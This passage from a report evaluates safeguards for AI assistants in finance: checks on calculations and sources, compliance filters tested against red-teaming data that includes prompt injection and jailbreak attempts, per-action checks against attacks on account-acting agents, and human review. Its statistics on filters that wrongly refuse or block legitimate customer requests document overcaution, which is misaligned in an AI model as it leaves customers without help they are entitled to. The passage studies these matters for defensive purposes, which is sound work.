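Coverage also depends heavily on the library of contracts. Ko and colleagues generated the library from the test questions and their reference formulas, so every ordinary question had a matching contract. They then rebuilt the library with 50 formula families and asked 199 questions that it did not cover. VerifiQuant declined 88.9% of them and got 7.0% right, while the system with no checks got 95.0% right. VerifiQuant gave wrong numbers for 4.0% of the questions and the system with no checks for 4.5%, so declining so many questions barely reduced the number of wrong answers.

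Another test used 80 questions that five people with finance training had labelled without seeing the contracts. They judged that 46 called for something other than a plain number, such as a request for more information. VerifiQuant gave a number for four of these, the single-prompt system for six and the system with no checks for 26. But VerifiQuant answered only seven of the 34 questions that allowed a number, mostly because it selected no contract for the others.

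When the same model answered in plain text, it gave a number on only 10 of the 46. Giving a model formulas and asking it to write a program seems to make it more likely to calculate something. A firm that adds program-aided calculation to an assistant should therefore test it on questions with missing facts, even if accuracy on ordinary questions has improved.

A lender with a dozen loan products could write a contract for each, so limited coverage would be less of a problem for its loan assistant than for one that answers any question about money.

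### Checking and repairing a portfolio

Code can also correct an answer that breaks a rule. In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) had three models build portfolios from 16 exchange-traded funds for conservative, moderate and aggressive investors. Each request included a nudge, such as a strong preference for technology or small companies.

The first check was a schema check, which confirms that an output has the required format. Here the draft had to list funds with weights that were not negative and added up to 100%. The code then tested the draft against limits on volatility (how much the portfolio's value swings), average fees, overall concentration, the largest single fund and the largest sector. The conservative investor could have at most 25% in one fund and 30% in one sector. The measure of overall concentration was:

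concentration = sum of the squared weights

A portfolio with everything in one fund scores 1, and a portfolio split equally among eight funds scores 8 × 0.125² = 0.125. The conservative limit was 0.12, so a conservative portfolio needed at least nine funds.

The researchers tested each model on 21 scenarios in three ways. The table shows the share of portfolios that broke at least one limit before repair.

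| Model | One draft | Draft, critique and rewrite | Best of five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.0% | 81.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.2% | 57.1% | 52.4% |

The five-draft method had the lowest violation rate for every model. Kukreja and colleagues call it self-consistency, but the improvement came from an external measure, because the system kept the draft with the smallest measured violation of the limits. Even then, about half of the selected drafts broke a limit, including every portfolio for a conservative investor in all nine settings.

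When a draft broke a limit, software replaced it with the closest portfolio that met all of them. It measured the distance between the two portfolios as:

distance = √(sum of (new weight − old weight)²)

Suppose a draft puts 60%, 25% and 15% in three funds, and the only limit is 45% in any one fund. The first fund must lose 15 points. The closest permitted portfolio shares them equally between the other two funds, giving 45%, 32.5% and 22.5%:

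distance = √(0.15² + 0.075² + 0.075²) = 0.184

Moving all 15 points to the second fund would also meet the limit, but the distance would be 0.212. Kukreja and colleagues also added a small penalty for volatility, so their software might choose slightly different weights.

None of the portfolios broke a limit after repair. This is expected, because the software searches only among portfolios that meet the limits, so it succeeds whenever one exists and the search works properly. Repair changed the portfolios by a median distance of 0.066, counting drafts that needed no repair, but the conservative portfolios needed much larger changes, of roughly 0.22 to 0.46.

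### Why a permitted portfolio may still be unsuitable

The repair in the three-fund example uses only the weights. If the first fund holds government bonds and the other two hold shares and gold, the repair moves 15% of the client's money out of bonds and into riskier assets. A limit on the largest fund cannot prevent this, though a volatility limit could prevent some of it.

In a similar case, one test draft put a conservative investor's whole portfolio in a broad US bond fund. The limits allow at most 25% in one fund, so the repair has to move at least 75% of the money elsewhere. That could improve a simple, low-risk portfolio or make it worse, depending on the client, and the code has no information about the client beyond the risk profile.

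Suitability depends on many facts that these limits leave out. The client may need the money in six months, have high-interest credit card debt, or owe tax if she sells her existing investments. Kukreja and colleagues chose the limits as rules of thumb, not legal requirements, and did not model returns, taxes or trading costs. If the assistant has put the client in the wrong risk profile, the code will enforce the wrong limits.

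The distance between the draft portfolio and the repaired one can help a firm decide what to do with the repaired version. A small correction may need only a note, but a large one means that enforcing the limits changed most of the draft. The model's written explanation may then no longer match the portfolio, so the firm should escalate the case to an adviser instead of sending the client the new weights with the original explanation. For an assistant that places trades, rejecting an order that breaks a limit may be safer than changing its size.

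### Testing each claim against its source

A figure can be present and within limits but still be wrong. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found a chatbot using the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, a different company. Others combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, or compared debt in dollars with a market value in euros. A program given these figures will calculate correctly but still produce a wrong result. VerifiQuant has the same weakness, because it does not check whether the model copied an input from the right place.

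Finding these errors requires comparing each figure with its source. The usual method has four steps:

1. The system retrieves the relevant filing, tariff or account entry.
2. A model splits the answer into separate claims.
3. The system matches each claim to a passage, a table cell or a database field.
4. It marks the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.

Suppose an assistant writes, "The arrangement fee on your loan was £95 in March 2026." *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) splits answers into the entity (here, the customer's loan), the measure (the arrangement fee), the value (£95) and the date (March 2026). Finding £95 somewhere in the tariff is not enough to verify the answer, because it might be the fee for another loan or another year.

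Checks also need to account for units. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find financial data, treats 13.359 million and 13,359 thousand as the same value, but marks an answer wrong if it is a thousand times too large or has the opposite sign. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on US company filings, has separate error categories for wrong units, wrong periods and correct figures used in the wrong formula. A firm that counts these errors separately can tell whether to fix the search, the unit conversion or the choice of formula.

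*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a more complete system for checking answers about company filings. It sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. For a stated figure, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and compares them with table cells. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it identifies the formula from a library of 47, finds the inputs in the tables and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

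If the system finds no evidence for a claim, it marks the claim as unverifiable instead of assuming it is true. For example, if an assistant quotes a fee that is missing from the retrieved tariff, the unverifiable mark should lead to another search or an escalation.

These checks use trained models as well as code. The models split the answer into claims, match the claims to evidence and give many of the verdicts. They have an advantage over the model reviewers in earlier sections because they are given the source, but they can still misread it.

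### How many errors do record checks catch?

Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had written about company filings. It caught 90.2% of the wrong claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were wrong. A method that checks for disagreement among repeated answers caught 76.5% of the wrong claims, and 69.4% of the claims it flagged were wrong. On a score that combines these two rates, FinGround led by about 16 to 20 points on each of the six types of claim.

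If 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, FinGround would catch 180, miss 20 and raise 14 false alarms at its reported rates. The paper also gives a false positive rate of 6.1%, which would mean 49 false alarms if it refers to the 800 correct claims. These two false alarm counts are hard to reconcile, so a firm should measure false alarms on its own documents before deciding how many staff it needs to handle them.

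Small numerical errors were harder to catch, and FinGround caught only 71.4% of those within 5% of the true value. The error in the earlier loan example, £11,959.80 instead of £11,599.80, is in this range. About half of the false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately", and about a third came from figures that a company had later restated. A firm could reduce false alarms from hedged wording by having the assistant quote exact figures.

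Guo and colleagues' other results show that supported claims do not guarantee a correct answer. On one set of questions about company earnings, they compared FinGround with GPT-4o using the same retrieved documents. A smaller share of FinGround's claims were unsupported (3.6%, compared with 11.3% for GPT-4o), but it answered about the same share of questions correctly (75.1%, compared with 75.8%). An answer can contain only true statements about a filing and still use the wrong year or leave out the figure the customer wanted.

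The researchers also ran a four-week trial with 24 analysts at one financial firm. The analysts reported 27 missed errors in 1,847 queries, and more than half involved calculated figures whose inputs the system had not retrieved. The true number could be higher, because the analysts could report only errors they noticed. The trial had no comparison group, and one of the researchers works for an AI company.

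Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, give a more detailed picture of which errors get through. They used a language model to write wrong answers about US company filings, then had another model-based detector compare the answers with the filings. The miss rate varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or misstated regulation | 5.3% |
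| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company, person or other entity | 17.6% |
| Conclusion that the filing does not support | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |

Comparing a number with a filing is fairly easy, but judging an inference drawn from that number is much harder. A record check would therefore be more likely to catch an incorrect interest rate than a mistaken claim that a customer can safely afford the loan.

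The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, which implies only about a dozen false alarms on 431 sound answers, or roughly 3%. But 89% of the test answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored higher. Chen and colleagues then raised the accuracy to 95.6% with a new prompt, but the improved detector could also see the correct answer. A live assistant would not have the correct answer to give the detector, so a firm should not expect the same result.

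A smaller comparison suggests that some numerical errors are much harder to detect than the table implies. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human judgements on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of the most obvious errors but 46.6% of the errors in the size of a figure. For claims that a text implied but didn't state, it missed 45.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on 12.0% of the cases where people found no error. These rates are imprecise because there were so few samples, but they are a good reason to test obvious and subtle errors separately.

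To measure how well a check works, a firm needs its own mix of known errors and correct answers, as it does when choosing a second model. The best-known collections of questions about financial documents are not enough by themselves, because they measure how well a model finds and uses information. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes three of them: TAT-QA, with more than 16,000 questions on text and tables; FinanceBench, with more than 10,000 on US filings; and SECQUE, with 565 written by experts.

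### Old sources and bad citations

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn that models can invent references or misread genuine documents, so an answer's citations need checking too. Code can confirm that a cited document exists and that a figure appears in it, but deciding whether the passage supports the whole claim is harder. For example, a tariff that lists a £95 fee does not prove that a particular customer has to pay it if some customers are exempt.

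Citations can also point to the wrong place. In Guo and colleagues' work, 23% of citations to table cells pointed to the wrong cell when the system split documents without preserving table structure. FinGround keeps the row and column headings with each piece of a table. The analysts in the trial strongly preferred citations to a specific row and column, which they could verify in seconds instead of minutes.

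Sometimes the documents do not contain the answer. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tested models as error detectors in Korean financial conversations. Even leading models struggled to judge whether the documents could answer the question, although they were competent at telling sound answers from faulty ones. A checker with this weakness might accept a similar product's fee when the customer's own product is missing from the tariff. The models also had trouble with small changes to financial terms.

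When a claim fails, the system can rewrite it from the source or remove it. Rewriting keeps more of the answer but can add mistakes. In FinGround's tests, 4.1% of rewritten claims contained a new error. If those errors are independent, an answer with three rewritten claims has about a 12% chance of containing at least one new error. Guo and colleagues suggest using FinGround's option to remove unsupported claims for high-stakes regulated work.

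A record check also cannot find an error in the record itself. Guo and colleagues stress that "supported" only means a claim agrees with the retrieved source, which may be wrong. If an assistant retrieves a web page with the capital gains tax rates from before October 2024, an answer that uses those rates will pass the check.

When figures conflict, FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This is a sensible default for restated accounts, but some questions need an older figure. A customer who sold shares in September 2024 needs the tax rate from that time, even if she asks in 2026. The firm's records therefore need to show when each rate or fee applied, and the code has to compare those dates with the transaction date. If the customer has not given that date, the assistant should ask for it before choosing a rate.

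## What do filters on questions, answers and actions catch?

A firm may not be allowed to give an answer even if it agrees with every record. If an assistant lists a fund's past returns correctly and then tells the customer to buy it, a record check will pass the figures, but a firm without permission to give investment advice has broken the rules. Filters are meant to catch cases like this. General-purpose filters missed most of the financial risks in a large test by Bloomberg, the financial data company. Filters trained on financial rules have done better, though mostly on their makers' own tests. For assistants that can act on accounts, checks before each step stop many attacks, but the strictest checks also stop most legitimate work.

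### Where a filter sits and how it works

An input filter screens the customer's question before it reaches the model. An output filter screens the draft answer before the customer sees it. An action filter screens each proposed step, such as a payment, before the software carries it out.

An input filter alone is not enough, because a harmless question can get a bad answer. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of 1,020 question-and-answer pairs in Chinese, which three financial experts labelled as compliant or not. The answer broke a rule in 30.9% of the pairs, and about one in ten of those answers followed an acceptable question. Much more often, in 44.9% of the pairs, the question was improper but the answer was fine, so an input filter would have blocked an exchange that the model handled properly. These shares would differ in a live service, because some of the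 answers came from models whose safety training had been removed.

An output filter usually needs to see the question as well, because a harmful answer can seem harmless on its own. An example is "That company is great at it" when the customer has asked for an accounting firm that would help avoid audits.

The simplest filters use word rules, which block listed words or phrases. They are predictable and need little computing power, but they can't detect a customer's intent. Dou and colleagues' training data includes the questions "How to fabricate financial statements" and "How to identify fabricated financial statements", and a rule that blocks "fabricate" would stop both, even though an auditor might ask the second. A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled examples, but only for the kinds of harm in those examples. A general model prompted with a written policy is easier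 to update, because the firm can edit the policy, but it has the weaknesses of any model used as a judge.

### Rules given by prompt alone

Instead of using a filter, a firm can instruct the assistant to follow the rule. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots in which the FCA did this. The first was the jargon explainer mentioned earlier, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defined 241 financial and economic terms under an instruction never to give financial advice. FCA staff gave the definitions at least four out of five for accuracy in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. They also rated misinformation, jargon and the choice of examples, but not whether the models had followed the rule on advice. A request to define a term such as "annuity" is unlikely to lead a model to give advice anyway.

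The second pilot came closer to advice. The prompt described the model as "an experienced financial advisor" but forbade it to give financial advice, an awkward combination of instructions. The opening question came from a saver with a £40,000 income who could save an extra £200 a month and wanted to know the options. Ahmed and colleagues reviewed the answers, adjusted the prompts and selected the best responses before any participant saw them. Participants could choose follow-up questions only from a fixed set. The pilot therefore did not test how well the rule would work if customers typed their own questions.

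Fixed questions with approved answers are a strong control because the firm can read everything the assistant will tell a customer, but they also make the assistant less useful. Few participants engaged with the chatbot, possibly because they could not ask their own questions. Those who had only the chatbot were worse at picking the right savings account than those who read a question-and-answer page. The FCA has since started testing with firms, and Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first to take part.

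### Harm that depends on who is speaking

Some content is harmful in any setting, such as racial abuse or help with planning a violent crime. Other content is a problem only because of financial rules. A promotion that mentions a fund's gains but not its risks is unbalanced, even if every statement in it is true. A remark about next week's merger may help someone trade illegally on inside information if the merger is still secret.

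A general filter has no information about which kind of firm is using it, but the same sentence can be proper for one firm and improper for another. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant recommending a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds. Such advice is a wealth manager's core business, although it still has to suit the client. A software company that gives the same advice may accidentally become an unlicensed adviser.

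General safety standards can also be too lenient for finance. Gehrmann and colleagues discuss one that accepts specialist advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules that apply to a broker or an investment manager.

Gehrmann and colleagues, most of them Bloomberg staff, drew up 14 categories of risk for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. Two are placeholders for rules specific to a country or product. The other 12 range from financial misconduct to offensive language, and the researchers merged two of them for their experiment.

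### How general filters did on financial questions

The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and they questioned several systems that answer financial queries using news and company filings. At least three trained annotators labelled most items, and the majority label was used. The data included 10,400 questions, of which 5,898 were unsafe, and 7,340 answers, of which 772 were unsafe. Specialists also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should stop.

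Gehrmann and colleagues ran four open filters on this material: Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3; AEGIS, which builds on Llama Guard; and ShieldGemma, which builds on Google's Gemma models. They tested each filter with its standard instructions and again with an expanded prompt that described the financial categories.

With standard instructions, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe questions and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers. The next table shows the share of unsafe questions caught in each category by the two filters that did best with standard instructions and by ShieldGemma with the expanded prompt. A question counts as caught if the filter flagged it for any reason, even the wrong one.

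| Category | What it covers | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial impartiality | Investment advice, price forecasts, suggested trades or brokers | 32% | 5% | 73% |
| Financial misconduct | Inside information, collusion, market abuse, bribery | 37% | 43% | 55% |
| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive non-public information | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Personal information | Details that identify a person | 41% | 6% | 41% |
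| Counterfactual narrative | Content built on an untrue premise | 16% | 13% | 26% |
| Defamation | False claims that damage a reputation | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Discrimination | Biased language or effects (10 questions only) | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Offensive language | Vulgarity and abuse | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Irrelevance | Off-topic requests, including medical or legal advice | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | Attempts to override the system's instructions | 17% | 12% | 20% |
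| Social media headline risk | Violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and similar topics | 26% | 46% | 42% |

Almost every filter let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a well-known US share fund, and all of them let through a question about keeping a breach of environmental or governance standards out of a quarterly disclosure.

Some of the low scores are unsurprising because even the expanded prompt did not cover irrelevance, discrimination or prompt injection. Meta offers a separate model for prompt injection, which the researchers did not test. The last row is more worrying because these filters were built to detect violence and weapons. When Llama Guard 3 also had to identify the right category, it scored 0.34 there, compared with the 0.94 its developers reported on their own test. Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that slight differences in definitions between the tests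 explain only a small part of the drop.

ShieldGemma's 73% on advice came with many false alarms. With the expanded prompt, it flagged 35% of all unsafe questions and 32.8% of ordinary business questions, so it barely distinguished between them. For Llama Guard 3, the same change raised detection from 22% to 23% and false alarms from 0.2% to 5.2%. Describing a new category in the prompt didn't enable filters trained on other categories to recognise it.

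The filters date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions came from people trying to cause trouble for professional systems, so the figures do not predict what a high-street bank would see today. But they are still a good reason to distrust a vendor's headline score.

### Have finance-specific filters closed the gap?

Dou and colleagues, most of whom work for Alibaba, trained a filter on financial rules directly. They took 3,120 documents from Chinese regulators, extracted 35 types of violation and used language models to write questions and answers of each type. FinGuard, the small model they trained on this material, was then compared with larger general models and with general filters, using a measure called F1:

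F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the filter's flags that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe items that it flags. The table gives F1 out of 100. The second row follows from the share of test items that were unsafe, which was 72.9% for questions and 30.9% for answers. The paper does not report that row.

| Filter | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
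| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Flagging everything | 84.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompted with the policy | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted with the policy | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.9 | 28.9 |

The result on questions is much less impressive than it looks, because a filter that blocked every question would score higher than GPT-5.1 and within six points of FinGuard. The result on answers is better evidence. If FinGuard's precision and recall on answers were equal, it would catch about 269 of the 315 unsafe answers and wrongly flag about 46 (6.5%) of the 705 safe ones. The actual balance between missed unsafe answers and wrongly flagged safe ones could be better or worse for customers, and it can't be worked out from F1 alone.

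FinGuard also had an advantage because the same process produced its training data and the test questions. To test it on unfamiliar rules, Dou and colleagues wrote 100 improper questions based on ten policy documents from new sources. FinGuard's F1 was 68.4 before further training on those documents and 93.6 after. Because every question was improper, these scores mean that it caught 52 of the 100 before the extra training and 88 after. For the same reason, the test didn't measure whether the extra training also made FinGuard block more acceptable questions.

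Other papers offer similar but inconclusive evidence. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a filter for specialist fields that recognises technical terms that also have everyday meanings, such as "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value a lender gives to collateral. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested commercial products on requests that might break financial policies. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had average F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.67 on two sets of policies, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero on both. Buying a filter from a large supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that it will detect such requests reliably.

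The gap has narrowed for firms that train a filter on their own rules. It is harder to tell whether it has closed, because Dou and colleagues did not test FinGuard on Bloomberg's questions and their data covers only Chinese rules. FinGuard also scored below the best general filters on general harms, so a firm using a similar filter would probably want to keep a general one too.

### Checks before each action

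If an assistant can act on accounts, an output filter may come too late, because it would check the message confirming a payment after the payment had been made. Checking only the customer's first message doesn't solve this, because the risk may appear several steps later.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, built a system that checks every step before it happens:

1. Fixed rules give the customer's messages a risk score between 0 and 1.
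2. Other fixed rules score the proposed action, for example by the authority it requires, the sum involved and whether the assistant has skipped a verification.
3. The higher of the two scores becomes the risk of that step. If the risks of the last five steps add up to more than 1.0, a stronger model reviews the action. Otherwise a cheaper one does.
4. The reviewing model labels the action safe, uncertain or unsafe. The system blocks unsafe actions. For uncertain ones, it shows the assistant the warning signs, and the assistant can continue, change its plan, refuse or escalate.

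Adding up the risk scores helps catch a series of steps that each look minor. If five steps each score 0.22, the total is 0.88 after the fourth and 1.10 after the fifth, which is over the threshold, so the fifth step goes to the stronger model.

Jia and colleagues tested the system on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases in areas such as mortgages, insurance and securities. The assistant was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Every version started with the benchmark's own compliance instructions.

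| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Eight more safety instructions in the prompt | 28.0% | 38.3% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, stronger model at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, strict setting | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness reduced the number of successful attacks from 41 to 16, but also led to two fewer legitimate approvals. The second row shows the effect of adding instructions to the prompt, which the FCA pilots did not measure. The instructions prevented 11 attacks, but 30 still succeeded.

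The experiment's weak point is that the assistant approved only 44 of the 107 legitimate cases even without any added protection (first row). No bank would launch an assistant like that, and one that completed 95% of legitimate requests before protection was added could lose many more than two points afterward. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and advise caution about differences of less than about five points. They also used fixed attacks, so an attacker who studied the system might succeed more often.

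Most of the benefit may come from having a capable model review each step. A plain GPT-4o review of every action let through 17.8% of attacks, compared with 15.0% for FinHarness, and the difference could easily be chance. FinHarness's clearer advantage is lower cost, as it called the stronger model 138 times, compared with 646 for a version that always used that model. On a separate set of attacks, FinHarness did worse than the cheap reviewer against some of the plainest ones, which suggests putting a simple blocking rule in front of the models.

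The timing of the review mattered a lot. When the plain GPT-4o reviewer checked each action after it happened, 38.3% of attacks succeeded, the same as with no added protection.

The last two rows of the table show how false alarms build up over a task. If a check wrongly blocks a share f of proper steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that a legitimate task with n steps gets through is:

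chance of completion = (1 − f)^n

FinHarness labelled 5.0% of the steps in legitimate cases unsafe. At that rate, about 81% of legitimate four-step tasks would get through. The GuardAgent version labelled 23.6% unsafe, which would reduce the share to about 34%, and it actually stopped 68 of the 107 legitimate cases. Jia and colleagues had to adapt GuardAgent and InferAct to the benchmark, so the original systems might do better. But any firm that sets a false alarm target for single steps should first work out what share of legitimate tasks would be stopped at that rate.

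### What a wrong refusal costs

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 questions a day and 100 of them are unsafe. At the rates in Bloomberg's test, Llama Guard 3 with its standard instructions would catch 22 of the unsafe questions and wrongly refuse about 20 safe ones. ShieldGemma with the expanded prompt would catch 35 and wrongly refuse about 3,250. Switching to ShieldGemma would catch 13 more unsafe questions a day, with roughly 250 more wrong refusals for each, so it makes sense only if missing an unsafe question does at least about 250 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

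Holding up legitimate requests is reasonable for some actions, but rarely for information. A customer whose £20,000 transfer waits an hour for approval has lost little compared with one whose savings have gone to a thief. But someone who asks how a scammer took her money uses the same words as a scammer, and a filter that turns her away may delay her until the bank can no longer recover the payment. A customer who asks whether to stop pension contributions to cover rent arrears also needs help quickly, though she is asking for something close to personal advice.

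None of these tests tracked what people did after a refusal, but some would presumably ask a public chatbot instead. TechRadar's *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions* reports an FCA review in which more than a quarter of UK consumers trusted such chatbots for money advice, and the ones that Saturn tested failed more than half of its questions. A firm that refuses too readily records fewer errors, but its customers may get worse answers elsewhere.

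When a filter detects a request for a personal recommendation, the assistant can explain the options in general terms and offer an appointment with an adviser instead of ending the conversation. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest a similar approach for research tools. An analyst may have good reason to ask whether a company has used child labour, so adding a disclaimer to the answer may be better than blocking it, but requests for inside information should be blocked.

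To measure how often its filter blocks legitimate questions, a firm needs its own version of Bloomberg's 649 ordinary questions, including many from customers who are in debt, bereaved or victims of fraud. The set also has to be large. The original Llama Guard blocked none of the 649, but that result is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 0.5%, or almost 50 wrong refusals a day at a firm that receives 10,000 questions daily.

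## When does human review catch what the system misses?

When a filter or an uncertainty threshold stops an answer, a person usually has to decide what happens next. In experiments, people who reviewed AI suggestions caught most copying errors but only about a third of the errors that they had to apply a definition to catch. They also rejected enough good suggestions to lose much of the benefit of an accurate system. Reviewers seem to do better when they have evidence they can check and a specific question to settle, but escalated answers do not always come with either.

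### Four forms of human review

A firm can have staff approve every output, review only escalated cases, review a random sample, or watch the assistant as it works and be able to stop it.

| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Time available | Errors the reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | The draft and, ideally, the client's file | Minutes, or less when volume is high | Any error that the draft or the file reveals |
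| Review of escalated cases | A stopped case and the reason for stopping it | Minutes to days, while the customer waits | Errors and missing facts in stopped cases only |
| Review of a random sample | Finished answers and the records behind them | As long as the firm allows | Silent errors and repeated faults, usually after customers have the answers |
| Live supervision | A stream of actions as the assistant takes them | Often seconds | Odd amounts, wrong payees and runaway repetition |

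Unless a person approves every output, errors that the system doesn't flag can reach the customer without review. The reviewer also needs the right material to catch these errors. An adviser who sees only a finished suitability report may notice an odd choice of fund, but she needs the client's file to notice that the assistant got his retirement date wrong.

Escalation leaves the reviewer with fewer cases and more time for each, but she never sees the errors that the earlier checks passed. A random sample can expose those errors, though it is much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If 2% of answers contain a fault, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer. If the fault affects one answer in 1,000, the chance is only 14%.

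Live supervision suits assistants that trade or make payments. In a few seconds, a supervisor can see that the assistant has placed the same order 40 times, but she can't check the valuation behind that order. Stopping the assistant also does little good once an irreversible payment has left the account.

### Employees and customers as reviewers

An assistant can also ask the customer to confirm an answer or an action. This works when the customer knows the relevant fact best. For example, a customer who only wanted to know what would happen if she paid £2,000 off her mortgage would refuse to confirm the payment.

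But the customer who asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" would probably confirm a £25,000 payment, because the mistake was his own. A qualified employee would know the limit but may not know what the customer intended, so a risky action may need confirmation from both. A firm should not count a customer's confirmation as a check on tax rules, interest conventions or suitability.

Qualified reviewers can still be misled by bad suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When participants saw only the AI's suggested label and it was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on those questions. Tutoring differs greatly from finance, but the small gap between the two groups is a reason for firms not to rely on job titles alone.

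### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act names this bias as a risk for people who oversee high-risk systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of older automation found that users overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. A reviewer of financial answers could make either mistake, by not noticing that an answer lacks a warning about rent arrears or by approving a payment calculated with flat interest.

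*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check figures from company reports. The researchers showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the US ten tables each of greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

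| Figure shown | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong because it came from another year or category | About 77% |
| Wrong under a definition in the instructions | 31% |
| Correct, but only a specialist distinction showed why | 21% |

The same pattern would be a problem for a lender. If the assistant wrote £11,959.80 instead of £11,599.80 for the total repaid on the £10,000 loan, a reviewer with the right total on the page would probably catch the slip. Treating the 6% as flat interest is an error of definition, and the participants caught fewer than one in three errors of that kind, even though the definitions were on the screen.

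Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also objected to fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Reviewers will probably approve more drafts, whatever their quality, if approval takes one click and rejection requires a long form.

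Neither paying a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants nor starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones made a meaningful difference. Early mistakes by the AI therefore did not make people more careful. Participants who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so its results can't separate the effect of automation bias from that of task difficulty. Crowdworkers may also care less than staff who have to answer for a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this second objection. Of the studies it reviewed where experts did tasks that matched their real work, three found fairly weak automation bias and four found none.

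Experience within a profession may matter too. According to CFO Dive, researchers who studied accountants warn that less experienced ones may rely on an AI even when its stated confidence is low. If a firm gives routine approvals to junior staff, its reviewers may therefore be the people most likely to accept a bad draft.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers who generally distrust machine advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion, can also make an accurate system worse. When most answers are already right, changing correct answers can do more harm than fixing wrong ones does good, as with self-correction.

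The best recent evidence from lending comes from *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), which recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. They decided whether to approve simplified versions of real loan applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. A decision was correct if they approved a loan that had been repaid on time or refused one that had not.

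A full risk score from a conventional prediction model raised the specialists' accuracy by only about two percentage points compared with no AI. A simpler signal, which showed only whether the score was above or below 50%, raised it by six points, and the specialists decided about 7% faster than with the full score. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that the simple signal closed 40% of the gap between what the specialists achieved with the full score and the best possible use of it. That gap was therefore about ten points, so the full score could have raised these experienced specialists' accuracy by about 12 points but raised it by only about two.

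The simple signal helped because it led specialists to follow the model more often, which was the right policy here because the score already reflected everything useful in the applications. But someone who reviews an assistant's draft is often there because she has information the assistant lacks, and a bare "approve" signal could discourage her from using it. A firm should simplify the signal only where it has shown that the system is more accurate than its reviewers.

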